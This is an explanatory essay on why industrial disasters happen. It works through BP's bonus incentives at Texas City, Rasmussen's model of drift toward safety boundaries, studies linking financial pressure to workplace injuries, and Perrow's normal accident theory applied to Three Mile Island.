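Postponed repairs caused a serious fire a year before the explosion. In 2003 an inspector recommended examining the outlet piping of a furnace, but nobody did. Staff later found that the piping had worn thin but restarted the unit without repairing it. The piping ruptured in March 2004, causing $30 million of damage. BP's investigators found "intimidation to meet schedule and budget".

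On 23 March 2005, operators restarting another unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Managers already knew that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and pressure valve were faulty, but nobody had repaired them. The liquid overflowed into a 1950s vent system that had never been connected to a flare, so it escaped into the open air and formed a vapor cloud, which ignited. The Chemical Safety Board found that budget pressure had affected several decisions not to replace the vent system.

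### What the inquiries showed and what they inferred

The company's documents establish the targets, the cuts and the neglected repairs, but it is an inference that managers made the cuts because of their bonuses. Many people at the refinery believed they did. Shortly before the explosion, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and concluded that meeting production and budget targets "gets recognized and rewarded before anything else". Hourly workers later told the review panel much the same about their supervisors. But the panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever intentionally withheld funding from safety projects to save money. Much of the decline also came before BP's contracts. Maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, and Amoco owned the refinery for nearly all of that time.

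One episode comes close to a test of whether bonuses direct attention. The refinery kept a list of process safety problems it had promised to fix, and the share it closed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. The process safety manager told the Chemical Safety Board that the rate had fallen since 2003, when the site dropped the measure from its bonus formula. (The panel reports that BP had historically put no process safety targets in refinery bonuses, so this one may have been a local addition.) The fall is what we would expect if bonuses do direct attention. However, this is one site over two years when money was also short, and staff can close an item on paper without removing the hazard.

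Bonuses alone can't explain why employees at BP's five refineries differed in their views of safety. All five refineries worked under the same system of contracts and bonuses, but in the panel's 2006 survey, 83 percent of the relevant employees at Cherry Point in Washington State agreed that short-term financial goals did not compromise process safety, compared with 54 percent at Toledo in Ohio. Other structural differences might explain the gap, since Cherry Point was smaller and simpler than some of the other refineries, and its managers had given a safety committee of 60 volunteers its own budget.

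### The Alaskan pipeline

There is less evidence on pay for the 2006 spill at Prudhoe Bay, where at least 200,000 gallons of oil leaked from a corroded pipeline. BP hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to find out why. *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep* (Loy, 2007) reports that the consultants found corrosion staff had to make "tradeoffs" to meet budget targets. They also found that BP lacked a good process for assessing corrosion risk, and that larger budgets alone would not have prevented the leaks.

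Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that the consultants' findings strikingly resembled her agency's at Texas City. According to *ALASKA* (2007), she added that cost cutting "became the driving factor in management bonuses and recognition". But she was comparing two reports at Congress's request, not presenting a study of how BP paid its Alaskan managers.

The evidence that budgets affected maintenance is better. *Cutting out safety*, in the Las Vegas Sun, describes internal emails in which field managers worried that cuts imposed from above were stopping necessary corrosion work. LawFuel, citing Reuters, reports that BP wanted to delete a finding that cost pressure had led it to cancel internal inspections of the pipeline that leaked. But *Lawmakers Find Cost-Cutting Led to BP Spill*, in Convenience Store News, reports that Bart Stupak, the congressman who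 led the investigation, called his evidence "circumstantial".

### Why a low injury rate can mislead

Most workplace injuries come from falls, vehicles, hand tools and the like, but explosions come from corroded pipes, faulty instruments and badly designed vents. Gloves and handrails don't stop explosions, so a company can get better at preventing injuries while its major hazards grow.

Suppose a refinery has 2,000 full-time workers and 20 recordable injuries a year, a rate of 1 per 100 workers. After a campaign about ladders and gloves, the number falls to 15, and the managers earn a bonus. In the same year, skipped inspections raise the annual chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but there is still a 99 percent chance that the year will pass without one. The campaign may not have caused the drop in injuries. If injuries happen independently, a refinery that averages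 20 a year will record 15 or fewer about one year in six by luck alone.

In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery reported their "best ever" injury rate to a visiting executive. Leaks and other releases from equipment, however, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers died in accidents at the site in 2004, yet BP raised its bonuses. According to the Chemical Safety Board, senior executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but did not because its injury rate had improved. The federal safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

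Texas City also had nine plant managers in about ten years. The Telos consultants found that saving money on equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come "later, on someone else's watch". A manager who expects to leave soon, much like the option holder in the previous section, shares in the savings but has little exposure to a disaster.

### Paying for one task out of two

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general analysis of pay for people who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A simplified version, without their treatment of risk, has a manager who puts effort x into a task the company can measure, such as cutting costs, and effort y into one it can't, such as controlling major hazards. The company pays a bonus of b for each unit of x. The manager also gets satisfaction worth m from each unit of either.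 The effort costs the manager

½x² + ½y² + kxy,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the tasks compete for the same time and attention. The manager works harder at each task until the last unit of effort costs as much as it brings in, so that

x + ky = b + m

y + kx = m.

The second equation can also be written y = m − kx. The bonus doesn't appear in it, but y falls by k for every unit the bonus adds to x.

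This affects how large the bonus should be. If a unit of x is worth v to the company and a unit of y is worth w, then each extra unit of x gains v but loses kw. The best bonus rate is therefore

b = v − kw.

The table shows some results for k = ½, m = 3 and v = 3.

| Bonus rate (b) | Measured effort (x) | Unmeasured effort (y) | Value of y at which this bonus is best (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
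| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A company that ignores hazard control pays the manager the full value of the measured task and gets no hazard control. If hazard control is valuable enough, the company does best to pay a flat salary, even though it could measure half of the manager's work perfectly well.

The result holds only if the tasks compete. If k is negative, each task makes the other easier, and a bonus for one improves both. Cost cutting clearly competes with maintenance, because the same dollar can't be both saved and spent on a valve. It is less clear that preventing injuries competes with preventing explosions, since a tidy site has fewer falls and may also make leaks easier to spot. At Texas City, the injury rate probably did more harm by reassuring executives than by taking managers' time away from process safety.

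### What moves managers

In the model, a company can protect the neglected task by paying less for the measured one or by finding a way to measure both. The choice depends partly on why bonuses work. In *Do incentives work?*, Maslen and Hopkins studied bonus arrangements at 11 companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They interviewed people, observed them at work, and read company documents to see how much incentives affected senior managers' daily decisions. Like BP, companies had historically left indicators of major accident risk out of these schemes.

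Maslen and Hopkins concluded that bonuses changed managers' priorities and behavior, although the idea that money might influence a safety decision makes people uncomfortable. They thought managers responded partly because they wanted the money and partly because a bonus satisfies a need for approval and for recognition as valuable contributors. *Paying Bonuses for Safety* (Maslen and Hopkins, 2014), a talk about the research, added the need to belong.

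If they are right, b in the model includes approval as well as cash. A small bonus could then have a large effect, and abolishing it would achieve little if executives kept praising whoever cut costs the most. Maslen and Hopkins recommend that companies that keep bonuses for financial results also pay bonuses for preventing major accidents. This is sensible if approval for financial results will continue anyway, but it requires a reasonable measure of how well a manager prevents accidents.

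Their method suits a question about motives, although managers may not know, or may not admit, how much money matters to them. It can't measure how many accidents a better bonus scheme would prevent.

### Attempts to repair the bonuses

After Texas City, BP cut some executives' bonuses. Browne's bonus for 2005 was 40 percent lower than for 2004, although the company had just had its best financial year. The review panel inferred that the explosion was at least part of the reason. Senior executives in refining and marketing received on average 13 percent less than their peers elsewhere in BP. The company also began to include process safety measures in refinery contracts and bonuses.

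On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. That October, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told staff in an email that the company would judge fourth-quarter performance solely on safety. *Safety Versus the Bottom Line* (Rowell, 2010) reports that the criterion was each business's progress in "reducing operational risks and achieving excellent safety and compliance standards". A pay consultant called this "highly unusual" and thought it might alarm shareholders.

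Dudley's rule removed the reward for output that competes with safety, and its wording covered major hazards as well as injuries. But three months is too short to reverse years of neglect, and staff could expect financial targets to return in January. The rule also left superiors to judge what counted as progress. BP was reorganizing its safety staff at the same time, so any effect of the bonuses would be hard to isolate.

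Transocean kept its usual bonus formula. Safety made up a quarter of its executives' annual bonus, and the company measured it by the rate of recordable incidents and by a score for how badly its incidents could have hurt people. Nine of the 11 dead were Transocean employees. Yet the company told shareholders in 2011 that, by these measures, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and it paid executives about two-thirds of their target for the safety part of the bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

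Transocean may well have calculated the figures correctly. It had thousands of workers around the world, so one disaster adds few incidents to the fleet-wide rate, however many people it kills. The board could also have overridden the formula, as it did the year before when it withheld executive bonuses after four deaths.

### Which measures are hard to manipulate

A bonus for having few incidents depends on how many incidents staff report. Persuading them to report 60 percent of incidents instead of 80 percent lowers the reported total as much as preventing a quarter of the incidents, and it costs almost nothing. *Deepwater Drilling* (Cohen, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2011), drawing on Hopkins's book about the Texas City refinery, reports that managers there sometimes sent injured employees straight back to work in a different role. One employee described managers encouraging someone with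 a minor steam burn to treat it privately so that it wouldn't count.

Workers may underreport injuries and incidents without being told to. When the whole site shares a bonus, a worker who reports an injury costs colleagues money. Workers at Texas City also feared blame, and reporting often achieved nothing. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only a third of the actions that its process safety investigations called for. In the review panel's survey, 47 percent of operators and 61 percent of contractors there agreed that workers didn't bother to report minor process incidents or near misses. Only 29 percent of operations managers agreed, which suggests that managers trusted the incident figures more than workers did.

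Deaths and large fires are almost impossible to hide, but they are too rare to be a useful guide from year to year. Small leaks are common enough to count but easy to leave unreported. Counting completed safety tasks avoids the incentive to hide accidents, but it encourages people to mark tasks complete without doing them properly. At Texas City, staff had checked off critical steps in the startup procedure without carrying them out. Test results for relief valves and alarms are more promising, because an inspector whose pay doesn't depend on the result can choose some of the valves and retest them. Judith Hackitt, who then chaired Britain's safety regulator, said that hazardous industries "still have a very long way to go" before they learn much from their measures of process safety. She was commenting on Hopkins and Maslen's work in *Risky Rewards*, a book based partly on the study of 11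 companies.

Instruments that record automatically are even harder to influence. In the five years before the explosion at Texas City, the refinery's computers recorded liquid in the tower rising above the level transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators had not reported these events, and managers had not looked at the records.

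## How cost and workload pressure move work toward danger

By 2005, overfilling the tower was the ordinary way to start the unit at Texas City, although it was not part of any bonus formula. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, had already explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how a workplace can reach this state without anyone choosing to be unsafe. He argued that before disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge, pressure to save money had been moving each organization toward its accident for some time, and that the disasters were not a coincidence of independent errors.

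### Three boundaries and two pressures

Three boundaries limit how a job can be done. Beyond one, the company goes broke; beyond another, the staff have more work than they will put up with; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. Inside these boundaries, people have a lot of freedom. Procedures never cover every situation, and nobody follows them to the letter, which is why civil servants can go on strike by "working according to rule."

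Conditions change from day to day, so people keep trying small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compared these variations to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give the otherwise random variations a direction. Managers press for lower costs, and staff find ways to do the job with less effort. Together, these pressures push work away from the boundaries of economic failure and excessive workload, and therefore toward the boundary of safety. This is called migration toward the boundary, or drift for short. If a crew crosses the boundary and can't get back, there is an accident.

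### Why layers of protection hide the drift

Dangerous plants and vehicles usually have several defenses, so that no single failure causes harm. But because nothing happens when one defense lapses, nobody notices.

Suppose a ferry makes 1,000 trips a year and has three independent safety checks, each of which fails once in a hundred trips. All three fail together about once in a million trips, or once in a thousand years. If one department stops doing its check, the remaining two fail together about once in ten years, but the next year still has a 90 percent chance of passing without an accident. The department has saved some time and sees no harm. Whether its shortcut is tolerable depends on whether the other departments still do their checks, which the department cannot easily find out.

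The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized on 6 March 1987, minutes after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. Rasmussen drew a tree of the decisions that led up to the accident. Heavy equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change how they docked. The crew were also working under time pressure and had fallen into unsafe habits. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own part of the business, and none of them could see all the decisions together.

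He concluded that removing the "root cause" of such an accident would probably only have delayed it until something else set it off. This seems too strong for Zeebrugge, where a lamp on the bridge showing whether the bow doors were shut would probably have prevented the disaster, regardless of what was happening with the cargo and the timetable.

### What Rasmussen would do about it

In Rasmussen's diagram, safety campaigns form a "counter gradient" that pushes work back from the boundary. They can succeed, but only while people keep them going, because the pressure from costs and workload never stops. Rasmussen therefore thought that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end," and that industries already fairly safe would need to change the conditions that shape behavior to become much safer.

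He was also skeptical of wider safety margins, because people adapt to them. A ship with radar can go faster in fog, and a driver with anti-lock brakes can brake later. Such improvements can even make things worse if they leave people less room to recover once they start to lose control.

His preferred remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practice handling situations near the boundaries. He thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than insisting on a large margin that pressure will wear away.

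Hopkins's remedy is to change the targets and reporting lines that create the pressure, while Rasmussen mostly takes the pressure as given and tries to help people resist it. In *Going solid*, a later paper on hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) accepted that managers have some influence over the gradients but not direct control.

### A short run of the drift

The drift can be written as a simple equation. Let x be the margin between current practice and the boundary of safety, measured once a month:

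xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − c − e + sₜ + uₜ.

Here c is the monthly push from cost pressure, e is the push from people saving effort, s is the effect of any safety campaign, and u is the random effect of local experiments, which averages zero. If the margin starts at 60, with c = 2, e = 1 and no campaign, it shrinks by 3 a month, ignoring u. The table compares three remedies, using a campaign with s = 3, which is strong enough to cancel the drift while the campaign lasts.

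| | Margin after 6 months | Margin after 20 months | Month when margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42 | 0 | 20 |
| Campaign for the first 6 months | 60 | 18 | 26 |
| Margin widened by 30 at the start | 72 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost pressure halved | 48 | 20 | 30 |

After six months the campaign looks better than the cut in cost pressure, but by month 20 it has fallen behind. A six-month campaign of this strength delays the point at which the margin runs out by exactly six months. The wider margin looks best for most of the run, but only because the table leaves out any reaction to the extra room. If managers see that room and raise the cost pressure from 2 to 3.5, the margin again runs out in month 20.

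Campaigns might also fade because people forget what they learned. *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022) describes a simulated workplace in which forgetfulness and complacency steadily raise the share of tasks done unsafely until it levels off at a worst case. Regular refresher training should fix the problem if forgetting is the cause, but not if workers remember the training and take shortcuts because they are under pressure.

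The random term is a monthly coin toss that adds 6 to the margin for heads and subtracts 6 for tails. Combined with the drift, the margin rises by 3 in a good month and falls by 9 in a bad one. One possible run is 60, 51, 54, 57, 48, 51, 54. The margin improves in four of the six months and ends only 6 lower than it started, so a manager could reasonably think that nothing much was wrong. About a third of six-month runs have at least four good months.

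### When the accepted limit moves

The equation leaves out people's tendency to pull back when they think they have gone too far. To account for this, Cook and Rasmussen added a "marginal boundary", the limit of what an organization treats as acceptable, which lies some way short of where accidents happen. Crossing it breaks a social norm, and staff who notice usually act quickly to get back inside, so culture does slow the drift.

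But the accepted limit can move too. People sometimes cross it deliberately to see whether it matters, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin." Usually nothing happens, so the limit gradually moves toward the accident boundary. If an organization gives up a tenth of the remaining distance in every quarter without an accident, less than half is left after seven such quarters. A painful accident moves the limit back.

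In a published simulation of Rasmussen's model, the boundary of acceptable performance also drifts, whereas in the equation above the boundary stays fixed and the work moves. The simulation reproduces "flirting with the margin" and the high risk of catastrophe that comes with it. This confirms that the verbal theory is internally consistent, but it is weak evidence about real organizations because the modelers built in the forces that Rasmussen described.

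Pressure to be efficient can also make the random steps larger. Cook and Rasmussen describe an American hospital that was completely full for about five weeks. At one point a patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One recovery room patient was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward, and the patient in the ward bed was waiting for a relative to drive him home. With a few empty beds, the relative's delay would not have affected surgery. When a hospital is already near its limit and has also lost its slack, a delay that small can push it past the limit.

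### Success and the loss of Columbia

Cost pressure is constant in the equation, but at NASA it may have grown with success. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Afterward, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues drew a simple diagram of how safety at NASA had eroded, then turned it into a simulation, in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005).

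In their model, outside pressure leads NASA to launch more often. When NASA succeeds, people expect still more launches, and the pressure rises. Meanwhile, budget cuts and the demand for launches reduce the effort that goes into safety. Fixing problems reduces it further, because the program then seems safe and people become complacent. Accidents usually take years to follow, so the cuts seem harmless, which encourages more cuts.

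In the researchers' simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles, increasing unnoticed each time as safety efforts shrank. They concluded that NASA should examine safety most carefully when the program seems most successful. This advice is useful because managers are least likely to order a review then.

Dulac and colleagues acknowledged that such a simple model could offer only limited insight, so they built a larger one, which they also used to study NASA's plan for an independent technical authority. In the larger model, contracting out more work made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee its contractors properly, and then risk rose steeply. If real organizations behave like this, a manager who contracts out a little more each year and checks the results will find nothing wrong until it is too late. A weakness of both models is that their makers already knew the outcome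 and designed them to explain it.

### Injuries under financial pressure

Injury data offer a better test because they cover thousands of workplaces that had no disaster. They can show whether pressure makes work more dangerous, but not whether it does so through slow drift.

Every quarter, investors compare American companies' profits with analysts' forecasts, and even a small miss can be expensive. In late 2004, eBay missed by one cent a share and its share price fell 22 percent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, reasoned that companies that exactly meet or just beat a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. They compared injury and illness rates at these companies with rates at companies that missed or comfortably beat the forecast. According to The Pump Handle, the data covered 35,350 establishment-years (one factory, store or other site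 in one year) at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011.

Injury rates were higher at companies that had only just met earnings expectations. An article reposted by Metroforensics (2017) puts the difference at 5 to 15 percent, and Caskey and Ozel put it at roughly 12 percent in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). For a factory that normally has eight injuries a year per 100 workers, a 12 percent increase is about one more injury.

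Higher injury rates at these companies accompanied unusual spending cuts and more output per employee. The cuts and the added output correspond fairly closely to Rasmussen's two gradients, although here management imposed the heavier workload. The comparison group must include some companies that strained and failed, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. The study can't rule out that companies that manage their profits closely also differ in other ways.

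The link was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that did a lot of business with the government, which often won't accept bids from contractors with poor safety records. All three create a counter-pressure that, in the equation, acts like a campaign that doesn't need to be renewed.

A company can also neglect safety because it is short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 43,721 establishment-years at 2,251 American companies. When a company's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was 5.6 percent higher, and its rate of injuries serious enough to keep someone off work was 6.5 percent higher. Debt continued to predict injuries for at least two years, but future debt did not predict current injuries,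 so the accidents were probably not causing the debt. The delay also roughly fits the idea that damage from a tight budget builds up gradually.

Debt is not random, of course, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They found three:

- a 2004 law that briefly cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad from 35 percent to 5.25 percent;
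- the credit freeze of 2007 and 2008, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at the time;
- swings in the oil price, which changed the money available to oil companies' other businesses.

In all three tests, higher cash flow was broadly linked to fewer injuries. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced the injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent. The oil test covers only 19 companies, and the other two are also open to criticism, but it would be quite a coincidence if three unrelated events all gave misleading results in the same direction. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) adds that safety also gets worse when a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain more control, apparently because the lenders press for cost cuts.

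Companies can become more dangerous places to work as business improves. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell, and found that higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules overall. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also increases the revenue lost for each hour spent on safety instead of digging. When a mine received more cash without any increase in the value of its output, injuries fell. Shortage of money and pressure to produce are therefore separate dangers, and a boom can ease the first while worsening the second.

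### When more analysts mean fewer injuries

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies with more analysts had fewer injuries, although pressure from analysts' forecasts might be expected to have the opposite effect. An increase in analyst coverage from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a fall in injuries equal to 16.4 percent of the average rate, even after accounting for whether companies met or beat forecasts.

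Bradley and colleagues also looked at companies that lost analysts because a brokerage closed or merged for reasons unrelated to the companies' safety. Injury rates at these companies ended up 33.2 percent higher than at similar workplaces. This seems too large, since a company usually loses only about one analyst when a brokerage closes, but the direction of the effect is still informative. The researchers think analysts act as monitors. Companies with more analysts invested more in safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it.

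*Analyst Coverage and Earnings Management* (Irani and Oesch, 2013) complicates this explanation. It found that managers who lost analysts after brokerage mergers did less to manipulate profits through real business decisions, which can include cutting useful spending to hit a target. On that evidence, losing an analyst should reduce one cause of injuries.

The findings fit together if analysts' forecasts give managers a reason to cut corners this quarter while analysts' questions about accidents discourage it. The net effect would depend on which influence is stronger, so financial markets would not always push companies toward danger. This is still consistent with the structural claim, because who monitors a company and what they ask about are part of the outside pressure on its leaders.

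### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

A skeptic could argue that people read drift into events after an accident. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?*, an article on patient safety, describes it as a seemingly universal truth that investigators of major accidents find early warning signs. But investigators might find similar signs at any busy ferry company or refinery if they looked as hard, and most of those never have a disaster. Rasmussen accepted part of this argument, noting on his Zeebrugge diagram that an accident analyst can easily identify the pattern, while people making decisions at the time very likely "will not see the wood for the trees."

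The injury studies partly avoid the hindsight problem because they include workplaces with and without accidents, and in Cohn and Wardlaw's data the debt came before the injuries. But they don't track how defenses against a rare catastrophe slowly weaken, which is where hindsight is the greatest problem.

A falling margin could be hard to detect. Under the equation with coin-toss noise, a safety manager who measured the margin exactly every month would need about 16 months for the average fall to reach twice its standard error, a common test for telling a trend from luck. By then, 41 percent of such organizations would have had their accident. Real safety managers are worse off, because they can't measure the margin exactly and don't know where the boundary is. Cook and Rasmussen write, "Only accidents provide unambiguous information about its position."

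Nancy Leveson, one of the researchers behind the Columbia model, is more hopeful. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes her view that systems migrate toward higher risk in a predictable way, and that leading indicators (measures that change before an accident happens) can detect this migration. However, according to *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal*, finding adequate leading indicators is still difficult.

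For rare disasters, Rasmussen suggested starting from the risk analysis that justified building the plant. That analysis relies on assumptions, such as that a certain valve fails no more than once in a hundred tests. The plant may never have a major accident to learn from, but staff can test that valve hundreds of times and see whether the assumption still holds. Checking each defense separately in this way deals with the problem of hidden layers.

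*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) makes a similar point about an automated system that guides aircraft on a runway. Its operators might loosen the safety limits in good weather to fit in more flights. Performance improves, nothing goes wrong, and nobody considers it a violation. But the system no longer matches its safety case, the written argument that it was safe to put into service. Comparing daily operation with that document would reveal the change before a crash. At Texas City, managers could have done the same with the computer records of past startups.

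Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tried to measure how close running software was to its limits and whether it was moving toward them. A rule capped retries of failed requests at 50 percent of all attempts. In two test runs, retries made up 16.67 percent of attempts, but the share was falling in one run and rising toward the cap in the other. An ordinary compliance check would have treated the two runs as equally safe. Krasnovsky then lowered the cap to 20 percent, and the calculated distance to the nearest limit shrank from 1.394 units to 0.193, although the software's behavior had not changed. Someone who saw only the distance could mistake the effect of the new cap for a change in behavior. Krasnovsky has not shown that the method can forecast failures, and the caps were administrative rules rather than points at which the software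 was known to break.

The method also leaves out organizational pressure, which may be the easiest part to measure early. A company knows its maintenance budget and its overtime before either has had much effect on the work, and both usually vary less than people's day-to-day shortcuts. In the equation, a manager who already knows that cost and effort reduce the margin by 3 units a month can see where it is heading without 16 months of observations. It is harder to find out how much margin a given budget cut removes. The studies of debt and earnings provide rough estimates for everyday injuries, but not for explosions or shipwrecks.

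## Why normal accident theory doubts cultural remedies

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, thought that some technologies will have accidents even if everyone involved tries hard to be safe. His view, known as normal accident theory, differs from explanations based on bonuses, budgets or drift, which all identify something an organization could have done better. He reached it while writing a paper for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. If he was right, neither a better safety culture nor a better bonus scheme can make such technologies safe, and society has to redesign them or do without them.

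### Four small failures

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) describes an accident made up of minor faults. A bad valve upset the system that purified water for the steam generators, and the water stopped flowing. Backup pumps started, but workers had closed two valves for a routine test and forgotten to reopen them. As the reactor overheated, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. An indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed because it registered only whether the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had added this indicator after the same valve failed earlier.

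Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water. The operators saw pressure rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water, and cut the pumps back. They had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, and no instrument measured how much water still covered the reactor core. More than half of the core melted. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures alone, and three of them had happened before.

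In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back their emergency pumps while the reactor was losing coolant. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactors there and at Three Mile Island, wrote a memo proposing that the company warn its other customers. Staff passed the memo between departments for nineteen months, and the company sent it out only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

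The presidential commission saw this as a failure of communication, which a better culture might have prevented. Perrow disagreed. American utilities sent their regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and people could tell which one mattered only in hindsight. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts had feared that leaving the pumps on would do more harm. When the company did issue new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company changed them back to something closer to the old ones.

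This is good evidence that the right action was not obvious at the time, but weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented the accident. An indicator connected to the valve itself would probably have shown the operators where the water was going.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow generalized from two features of the plant. One was interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) gives the example of a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be next to the pump room. Oil seeped through the pump room into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The cargo could affect the engines because they were close together, although no designer had connected them.

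The other feature was tight coupling, which means there is so little slack between the parts that a disturbance spreads before people can respond. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other manufacturers' designs.

Training can't cover every way parts might interact. One operator testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position for no good reason. A thousand valves can form 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Nearly all these combinations are harmless, but nobody can rehearse them all. The industry trained its operators only for accidents with a single main cause.

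Failures are usually manageable in a system with only one of the two features. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but they have time to find a substitute for an absent teacher. Engineers can understand what has gone wrong with a failing dam, even though they have no time to spare. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

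### One organization, two kinds of authority

Complexity and tight coupling require opposite ways of running an organization. In a complex system, the people working with the equipment are the first to notice odd combinations of small failures, so they need the freedom to act on what they see. In a tightly coupled system, any action quickly affects everything else, so someone who can see the whole system has to decide, and everyone else has to follow a plan.

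| | Predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing: either central control or local discretion works | Universities: local discretion |
| Tight coupling | Dams: central control | Nuclear plants: both at once |

Three Mile Island shows that people can make mistakes both when they follow their training and when they use their own judgment. The operators made the accident worse by cutting back the pumps, as their training required. Later, a supervisor decided to release radioactive gas because of worries about running short of cooling water, though a Babcock & Wilcox official testified that there was plenty. Civil defense staff misunderstood the supervisor's warning and thought the island was being evacuated, and the release almost led to a real evacuation order.

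A strong safety culture makes people more careful, but they were already trying to be. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to be centralized and decentralized at once. He saw no clear solution except a massive and expensive redesign of the technology.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

The same reasoning counts against many structural remedies. After an accident, organizations tend to add safeguards such as alarms, backup pumps or inspections. Each addition can fail, and can affect the other parts in new ways. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, according to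 the publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The misleading indicator at Three Mile Island was also a new safety device.

Backups also help less than they seem to, because one mistake can disable several of them. An airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in 100 times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a maintenance mistake also disables both once in 1,000 times, the rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. A third pump exposed to the same mistake would reduce it only to about 10 in 10,000.

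None of this shows that safeguards usually do harm, because investigators can identify the accidents a safeguard caused much more easily than the ones it prevented.

### The argument from power

Perrow also argued that powerful people choose to build dangerous systems and run them hard, while others bear much of the risk. This argument doesn't depend on complexity. Production pressure makes all kinds of failure more common. Investigators tend to blame the operators, which lets owners retrain a few people instead of changing the plant. After Three Mile Island, the presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants hired by the nuclear regulator instead blamed the equipment, the way it displayed information, the emergency procedures and the training.

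Silbey, who drew on Perrow, objects to talk of safety culture for similar reasons. In her view, holding low-level workers responsible for accidents partly revives an attitude from the nineteenth century and earlier, before insurance and regulation spread the cost of accidents across society.

The public often pays for the damage. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits what a utility owes after a nuclear accident and passes the rest to taxpayers, which adds to the protection owners already get from limited liability. Perrow also describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by avoiding claims. It cut the number of property inspectors and accepted riskier properties to bring in more premiums. Fires and explosions increased, but the company was still better off financially.

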